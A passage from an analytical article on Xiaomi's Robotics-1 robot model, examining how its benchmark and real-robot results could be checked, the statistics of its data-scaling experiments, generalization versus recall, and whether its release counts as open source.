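RoboDojo is better in this respect because Chen and colleagues connected 30 models to a common system, XPolicyLab, and evaluated them under the same rules. This removes differences in the evaluation software, although some models may still have had better training settings. To check a baseline properly, a team would have to retrain it on the benchmark's data and tune it as carefully as Robotics-1 was tuned.

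A high score also can't separate the effect of Xiaomi's pre-training from the effect of training for the benchmark. For VLABench, Xiaomi added written step-by-step reasoning to the training data and trained the model to produce it in half of the examples. Xiaomi took the labelling method from ERVLA, so the comparison with that model is reasonable. The 11-point lead over π0.5, which scored 48.1%, may come partly from the extra labels.

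Separating the effect of pre-training from that of benchmark training would require a second model, trained on the same benchmark data but starting from the original Qwen3-VL weights. Xiaomi made that comparison on real household tasks, where pre-training helped a great deal, but didn't report it for any of the four simulated benchmarks. A team with the training code could do it for one benchmark at moderate cost.

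Simulators only approximate friction, soft materials, motor errors and camera noise, so a 57% success rate in a virtual kitchen doesn't predict 57% in a real one. Model rankings may carry over better than the scores themselves. NVIDIA found that rankings on its simulated benchmark RoboLab correlate strongly with those on RoboArena, where people test models on physical robots. But Xiaomi didn't use RoboLab, and a strong correlation across about twenty models of very different quality doesn't mean that a two-point lead in simulation will hold on a real robot.

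RoboDojo tests models more directly, with 18 real-world tasks on three types of robot. Its operators standardize the lighting, layout and scene resets, and developers can submit a model remotely. Xiaomi's July report includes only simulated results from RoboDojo. A real-world entry would show how Robotics-1 performs on physical robots that Xiaomi doesn't control.

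## What outside teams can and cannot reproduce

The easiest way to check Xiaomi's work is to rerun a checkpoint in a simulator. Outside teams might also want to repeat a fine-tuning run, repeat Xiaomi's tests on real robots, or retrain the whole model from scratch. The August release provides much of what they need for the simulator rerun and the fine-tuning, but much less for the real-robot tests. They can't retrain the model without Xiaomi's data, which matters because Xiaomi's most interesting claims are about what its huge pre-training run achieves.

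### Four things to repeat

| Task | What it needs | What the release supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Rerun a checkpoint | The checkpoint behind the score, evaluation code, a simulator | Evaluation code; benchmark checkpoints are unconfirmed |
| Repeat a fine-tuning run | A general checkpoint, training code, the settings, the same demonstrations | The checkpoint and the code; demonstrations are public only for the simulated benchmarks |
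| Repeat the real-robot tests | The tested checkpoints, a similar robot, unfamiliar homes, trial and scoring rules | Inference code; the tested checkpoints are unconfirmed |
| Retrain from the start | The UMI recordings and labels, Xiaomi's robot data, pre-training and labelling code, a computing cluster | Fine-tuning code, which may cover part of the training code |

Fine-tuning runs on simulated benchmarks are easier to repeat because the benchmarks' creators publish the demonstrations. A team with the general checkpoint and Xiaomi's settings can train on the same RoboCasa365 data and see whether it gets a similar score.

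Xiaomi used 144 hours of its own demonstrations for the printer, laundry and packing tasks. Neither 凤凰网科技 nor TechNode mentions these demonstrations in its report on what was released. Outside teams can follow the same procedure with new recordings, but if the printer task then succeeds four times out of ten instead of seven, the cause could be the operators, the robot, the paper or the model. For these tasks, outside teams can only attempt what a 2019 US National Academies report on science calls replication, which means getting a consistent result from new data. The report uses "reproducibility" for getting the same result from the same data and code.

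They would at least know how to score it, because Xiaomi's technical report lists the partial credit for every step.

The tests in unfamiliar homes are harder to repeat. Xiaomi names the four tasks and gives success rates, but the text of its report doesn't state the number of trials. The models tested also differed from the main one. Xiaomi pre-trained them on at most 20,000 hours of UMI data and, to limit overfitting, post-trained them on only a "diverse subset" of its in-house robot recordings. The 75% success rate reported for the 5.1B model therefore comes from a smaller training run. The technical report gives no success rate in these tests for a model pre-trained on all 100,000 hours.

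A team with a suitable robot could test the released checkpoint in several homes without fine-tuning, but would first need to confirm from the model card that it has been through both training stages. The result wouldn't confirm Xiaomi's 75% figure, but it would be more useful to anyone thinking of using the model.

### What two outside groups have done

Two research groups outside Xiaomi published work with Robotics-1 in October and November. Guo and colleagues fine-tuned it on RoboCasa365, using their method of giving more patches to important parts of an image, and scored slightly higher than Xiaomi had. Their work shows that outsiders can train the model further and run it on the benchmark, but it is a weaker check of Xiaomi's own score because the method changes the images the model receives.

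How much Guo and colleagues' work confirms also depends on which checkpoint they started from. If they used the general one, they did the benchmark training themselves, which would show that another team can bring the model to that level. If they used one that Xiaomi had already trained for RoboCasa365, Xiaomi had done most of that work.

The other group built *RobotAgentBench*, which tests robots in simulated homes modelled on a real one. Its researchers adapted the released checkpoint to the AgiBot G1, a two-armed robot on wheels, with 22 action values for the head, torso, arms, grippers and base. The benchmark's training set has 101.8 hours of demonstrations. They did the same with ten other robot models, including π0.5, InternVLA-A1.5 and LingBot-VLA2. All scores are out of 100:

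| Ability | Robotics-1 | π0.5 | InternVLA-A1.5 | LingBot-VLA2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carrying out a stated task | 18.1 | 13.1 | 11.3 | 6.5 |
| Finding out what needs doing | 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Choosing the right object from context | 15.8 | 16.7 | 10.8 | 1.7 |
| Recovering from a failure | 5.8 | 20.3 | 23.2 | 6.6 |
| Coping with disturbances | 21.6 | 8.1 | 44.2 | 10.2 |
| Average | 12.4 | 11.9 | 18.0 | 5.1 |

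Robotics-1 scored highest of the eleven models on carrying out a stated task and had the second-best average. The scores for stated tasks, recovery and disturbances measure partial progress, so a score of 18.1 doesn't mean the model completed 18% of the tasks.

Robotics-1's weak point was recovery, where the robot starts just after something has gone wrong, such as an object being knocked over, and has to notice and fix it. It scored less than a third of what π0.5 did. Xiaomi's technical report has no comparable test. With 30 trials in each of five situations, the gap is probably not due to chance, but it could come from how the researchers fine-tuned each model, so a team that cares about recovery should test it on its own robot.

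The small differences in the table mean little. Each model had 120 trials at choosing an object, so scores of 15.8% and 16.7% mean 19 and 20 correct choices, a difference of one.

*RobotAgentBench* also includes open-ended jobs, such as preparing dinner for someone with particular tastes. Robotics-1 scored 0.4 on these, and no robot model working alone scored more than 2.0. The researchers then had general-purpose AI agents, such as OpenAI's Codex, break the jobs into steps and write instructions for Robotics-1 and three other models. The agent whose instructions helped most tended to keep them short and simple and change them less often. Detailed commands that specify which hand to use may therefore be less helpful than Xiaomi's training examples suggest, though this comparison of instruction styles used only ten episodes per agent.

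Both groups tested Robotics-1 only in simulation. *RobotAgentBench* includes trials in the real home, but with other models. Teams can check the GitHub issue list for faults that users have found. Hugging Face's model pages link to models derived from a checkpoint.

Other developers have caught up with Xiaomi on RoboCasa365. In the 1 November leaderboard, which Guo and colleagues reprint, a model called Paimon-0 leads with 58.1% to Xiaomi's 57.4%, and two more models are within three points.

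### The recordings and their labels

None of this work includes pre-training, because outsiders don't have the data. Xiaomi's dataset contains 2.4 million separate recordings of more than 260 tasks, according to a company graphic reprinted by The Decoder. People made them with handheld grippers and egocentric cameras, which film from the wearer's viewpoint. The average recording lasts two and a half minutes.

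The collection's 1,700 scenarios average 59 hours each, but the hours may be spread unevenly. Household kitchens could have thousands of hours and building sites two. It is also unclear what Xiaomi counts as a scenario. If each one is a separate place, such as a kitchen, shop or workshop, 1,700 is a lot for a robot dataset. But a scenario could also be a type of activity in a type of place, in which case the number of separate places could be much higher or lower.

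Xiaomi labelled the recordings with Qwen3.5-27B, a model with 27 billion parameters. To keep the model running continuously, Xiaomi split the work between two groups of programs. One group cut the recordings into clips of equal length and held them in memory, which is faster than writing them to disk. The other sent the clips to the model, with hundreds of requests under way at any time. The labelling took roughly two weeks (336 hours), so the system processed about 300 hours of video per hour. Xiaomi doesn't give the clip length, but if each clip was ten seconds long, the system labelled 36 million clips, at about 30 a second.

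Equal lengths make the cutting easy because no one has to find where an action begins. But a cut can fall in the middle of a grasp, and Qwen3.5-27B then has to describe only part of the movement. Xiaomi's technical report shows examples of the descriptions but gives no error rate.

Xiaomi doesn't appear to have published the recordings, the descriptions or the labelling code. The announced release starts after pre-training. The labelling code is the easiest to replace, since an experienced engineer could download Qwen3.5-27B and write a similar system in a few weeks. The engineer would have to choose a clip length and write a prompt, and different choices would produce somewhat different labels.

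Replacing the recordings is another matter. Under the assumptions used earlier for fine-tuning (ten examples a second, 800 tokens each), one pass through 100,000 hours takes the 5.1B model about

$$3.6\times10^{9}\times2\times10^{13}\approx7\times10^{22}$$

operations. A graphics card that sustains 400 trillion operations a second would need 50,000 hours, and 512 such cards would need four days. Several companies and some universities could pay for that. The recordings take 100,000 hours of somebody's working time, which costs more per hour than a graphics card does, and that is before paying for grippers, travel, access to the buildings and recordings that turn out to be useless.

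The estimate of computing time may well be too low. Xiaomi says it used only 20,000 hours in its scaling experiments because its computing budget was limited, so its real runs probably made more passes or used more tokens.

The design of the original UMI gripper is public, so a group of laboratories could build copies and pool their recordings. Even with a tenth as much data as Xiaomi, they could repeat the half of its experiments that used the least data.

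### What the scaling experiments measured

The main evidence for Xiaomi's approach comes from experiments that varied the amount of UMI data used to pre-train the 5.1B model. Xiaomi gave every version the same post-training and tested each one in homes that were not in the training data. One version skipped the UMI stage and started from Qwen3-VL's original weights.

| UMI data in pre-training | Success on four household tasks |
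|---|---|
| None | 26% |
| 2,500 hours | 53% |
| 10,000 hours | 69% |
| 20,000 hours | 75% |

(The 69% follows from Xiaomi's statement that the last doubling added six percentage points.)

Post-training included all four tasks, so the experiments tested whether the robot could do them in an unfamiliar room with unfamiliar objects. They don't show that pre-training lets it do a task it was never taught.

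Without UMI data, the success rate was 26%. It doubled with 2,500 hours of the data and nearly tripled, to 75%, with 20,000 hours. The rise from 26% to 75% could be luck only if the number of trials were implausibly small.

Gains beyond 20,000 hours are much less certain. From 2,500 to 10,000 hours, each doubling added about eight points on average, and the next doubling added six. Going from 20,000 to 100,000 hours is another 2.3 doublings. If each of those also added six points, the success rate would reach 89%. If the gains kept shrinking, it might be 83% or so, and if the extra recordings mostly repeated what was already there, it could be barely above 75%. Xiaomi says performance "shows no sign of saturation", but its evidence is the six-point rise from 10,000 to 20,000 hours. Each version would have needed about 450 trials for a gap of that size to be twice its standard error. Xiaomi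 doesn't mention running that many, and it probably would have if it had done so by hand in strangers' homes.

The percentages give some idea of how many trials Xiaomi ran. On putting shoes away, the three model sizes succeeded in 58%, 75% and 92% of trials, which requires at least 12 trials per model, with 7, 9 and 11 successes. If Xiaomi ran 12, the 95% confidence interval is 47% to 91% for the 5.1B model and 65% to 99% for the 10.5B model, and the two models differ by only two successful trials. The sofa results of 80% and 77% need at least 30 trials, so Xiaomi either used different numbers of trials for different tasks or ran many more than 12 on the shoe task.

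Across all four tasks, the success rates for the three model sizes were 61%, 75% and 79%. The real-robot results give no reason to think that data matters more than size. Increasing the data from 2,500 to 20,000 hours, or three doublings, added 22 points, about seven per doubling. Increasing the model from 2.6 to 10.5 billion parameters, or two doublings, added 18 points, nine per doubling, though most of that gain came between the two smaller models. The uncertainty is large in both cases. The strongest evidence for the importance of data is the poor result of the version that had no UMI data. The Decoder's headline on these experiments was that more data beats bigger models, and Xiaomi did find that size had a smaller effect than data on errors in predicted movements.

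To check any of this, an outsider would now need the UMI recordings, Xiaomi's robot data, and the code and computing time to pre-train six versions. Checking would be easier if Xiaomi released the six pre-trained checkpoints. Anyone could then fine-tune all of them on the same demonstrations and compare the results, without access to the recordings. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, did something similar for language models in 2023 with Pythia, a set of 16 models with 154 checkpoints each.

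### Generalization or recall

If Robotics-1 tidies a shoe cabinet in a flat it has never seen, it may have learned something general about shoes, shelves and grasping, which engineers call generalization. Alternatively, some of the 2.4 million recordings may show a very similar cabinet with very similar shoes, and the model may be reproducing what the person did there. That would be a form of recall, even though the flat is new.

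More data should raise the success rate whether the model generalizes or recalls, because it gives the model more to learn from and makes a close match in the training data more likely. So the scaling experiments can't show which the model is doing, however many trials they had.

The Decoder raised this problem in July. It noted that Physical Intelligence drew criticism in April for saying its π0.7 model could generalize, when the model might have been recalling similar training data. The Decoder argued that Xiaomi's finding makes the question harder to resolve.

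With the training recordings, a researcher could largely determine how much the robot's performance depends on having similar examples in its training data. They could find the recordings most similar to each test scene and check whether the robot fails more often when the closest match is poor. A better method is to delete the close matches, retrain the model, and see whether performance drops. Xiaomi can run both tests but has reported neither, and outside teams can't run them without the recordings.

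The distinction between generalization and recall matters when a team has to predict where the robot will fail. A model that generalizes should cope with most sensible variations on what it has seen. One that relies on recall may be excellent in an ordinary flat and useless in a workshop with unusual tools, and a team that tested it only in the flat would not find this out.

The model might also do something in between, such as reusing a learned way of closing the gripper on a soft object while taking a new route to a new shelf. Most people would call that generalizing, since every skilled movement reuses something already learned.

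### A partial test with the released checkpoint

Outside teams can test the model on objects that can't have been in its training data, even though they can't remove recordings from that data. For example, a team could design and 3D-print new shoe-like shapes, which no one at Xiaomi can have recorded.

The team would then need a baseline without Xiaomi's training. The natural choice is plain Qwen3-VL of the matching size, joined to a diffusion transformer with randomly initialized weights. The team would fine-tune both models on the same demonstrations with ordinary shoes, then test both on the printed shapes and on ordinary shoes that were not in the demonstrations.

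The useful measure is how much the lead of Xiaomi's checkpoint over plain Qwen3-VL shrinks between ordinary shoes and the printed shapes. The printed shapes are probably harder to grip, so both models will do worse on them. As an invented example, suppose Xiaomi's checkpoint succeeds 80% of the time with ordinary shoes and plain Qwen3-VL 50%, a lead of 30 points. If the scores on the printed shapes are 70% and 45%, the lead is still 25 points, and the benefit of Xiaomi's training extends to objects it can't have included. If they are 50% and 45%, the lead falls to 5 points, and most of the benefit was tied to familiar objects.

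With 100 trials for each model on each kind of object, or 400 in all, the change in the lead has a standard error of about nine points. A drop in the lead from 30 points to 25 could easily be chance, while a drop from 30 to 5 would be hard to explain that way. In a simulator, a team can run thousands of trials and invent stranger shapes, but the results are less realistic.

Plain Qwen3-VL has never produced a robot movement, and 36 hours of demonstrations may be too few to teach it from nothing. If it fails every trial, the team learns only that robot training helps, which Xiaomi's 26% against 75% already showed. To make the comparison fairer, the team could first train both models on a public dataset such as DROID. Xiaomi's model has already been trained on DROID, so it would learn little new, while plain Qwen3-VL would get several hundred hours of robot training. The team should also try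 several learning rates for each model, since a rate that suits a model already trained on robot data may be too low for one that isn't.

This test can't separate the effects of Xiaomi's two training stages. A checkpoint that has been through both was trained on 100,000 hours of data from handheld grippers and 10,000 hours mostly from robots, and the robot data may account for much of its lead. If Xiaomi has also published a checkpoint from before post-training, the team could add it as a third model.

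It also covers only new objects. The kitchen, the table and the reach towards the shelf will all resemble something in the recordings. Printing can't produce a new kind of kitchen, but a simulator could supply a fairly unusual one.

### Whether "open source" is the right name

Xiaomi and the press call the model open source. The term has a settled meaning for ordinary software, but people disagree about what it should require of a neural network, because the code alone doesn't produce the weights.

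The Open Source Initiative, a non-profit that has maintained the standard definition of open-source software since 1998, published version 1.0 of *The Open Source AI Definition* in October 2024. Under this definition, anyone must be free to use, study, modify and share the system. The developer must therefore provide, under suitable terms, the parameters, the complete code for training and running the system, and detailed information about the training data.

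The parameters are the most open part of the Xiaomi-Robotics-1 release. At least one general checkpoint is public, and two research groups outside Xiaomi have trained the model further. Whether the parameters count as fully open depends on the licence.

Going by the announcement, the released code is incomplete. The definition covers the code that processed and filtered the data as well as the code that trained the network. Xiaomi used the same loss in both training stages, so the published post-training code may contain much of what pre-training requires. The system that cut and labelled the recordings is separate software, and nothing suggests that it is public.

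The definition requires a developer to give enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a "substantially equivalent system", but not to publish the data itself. This information includes where the data came from, how the developer selected and labelled it, and where to get any public parts. Xiaomi's technical report gives some of this. It describes the recording devices, the kinds of places, the labelling model and the pre-training mix of nine parts UMI data to one part images with text, and it names the three public robot datasets. It doesn't give the clip length, the labelling model's prompt, the hours for each kind of place or the rules for rejecting recordings. A skilled person could build something similar from the report, but would have to guess many of the choices that determine how well it works.

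Robotics-1 probably falls short of the definition on both code and data. Xiaomi could fix most of that without publishing any video, by releasing the labelling and pre-training code and writing perhaps twenty pages about how it collected and filtered the recordings. Xiaomi has good reason to keep the video private, because cameras in people's homes pick up faces, letters and children's bedrooms.

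Bradley Kuhn of the Software Freedom Conservancy, a charity that supports free-software projects, thinks even the definition is too lenient. In *Open Source AI Definition Erodes the Meaning of "Open Source"* (2024), he objected that it doesn't require developers to disclose enough of their training sets for the public to reproduce how a system was built. Robotics-1 falls far short of that standard. The Open Source Initiative uses the term "open weights" for models whose developers release the trained parameters but not the rest.

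Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, argued for a looser use of the term "open source" in *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* (2024), when his company released the weights of its Llama 3.1 language models but not their training data. He said organisations need to fine-tune models on their own data, run them wherever they choose and avoid depending on a single supplier. Weights are enough for all of that. The argument applies well to robots, since a company that wants a robot to refill printers doesn't need 100,000 hours of video and couldn't afford to train on it again. *RobotAgentBench* describes moving Robotics-1 to a different robot without any of Xiaomi's recordings.

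"Open weights, with fine-tuning code" is a longer but more accurate description of Robotics-1 than "open source". Buyers take "open source" to mean that outsiders can examine how a product was made. Outsiders can examine, change and measure Robotics-1, but they have to rely on Xiaomi's account for most of how it was made. Zuckerberg is right about what most users need, but that is a reason to release weights and doesn't settle what to call them.

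The "open-source" label matters when a research funder requires open-source tools, or when a customer asks a supplier what went into a model that will work in a hospital. In those cases, a team should describe the files it has rather than rely on the label.

### How other robot models compare

Physical Intelligence's openpi project is open in much the same way. It provides general checkpoints for π0 and π0.5, code for fine-tuning them, and some checkpoints for particular robots. Most of the company's own training data is private.

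Other people have already built on openpi and documented how. RoboCasa's *openpi* is a version that the benchmark's developers adapted for their own experiments. One script trains the model on a chosen mix of datasets, and a second loads the trained model and sends actions on request to a separate program that runs the simulated kitchen. Keeping the model and the simulator apart helps when they need conflicting versions of the same software. The instructions recommend a graphics card with at least 80 GB of memory for training and 8 GB for running the model. A team that wants practice at reproducing a published result could start there before moving on to Robotics-1.

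Robbyant, a robotics company that is part of China's Ant Group, trained LingBot-VLA on around 20,000 hours of data from nine kinds of two-armed robot, nearly three times what Xiaomi collected on its own robots. *A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model* (2026) announced the release of the code, the general model and the data for its benchmark, which covers 100 tasks on each of three robots, but not the 20,000 hours of training data. With the benchmark data, outside teams can repeat a fine-tuning run on real-robot demonstrations, which they can't do for Xiaomi's printer or laundry tasks.

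LingBot-VLA2 did much worse than Robotics-1 on *RobotAgentBench*, averaging 5.1 against 12.4, while π0.5 averaged 11.9. A more open release doesn't necessarily come with a better model, and a team choosing between these three has reason to try at least two.

OpenVLA, an older model, is a better choice than Xiaomi-Robotics-1 for research on training data. A group led by Stanford researchers released its weights and training code in 2024. They trained it on about 970,000 demonstrations from a public collection, fewer than half as many recordings as Xiaomi has, which took 64 graphics cards two weeks. Anyone with similar computers can remove every kitchen recording, train OpenVLA again and measure how much worse it gets at kitchen tasks.
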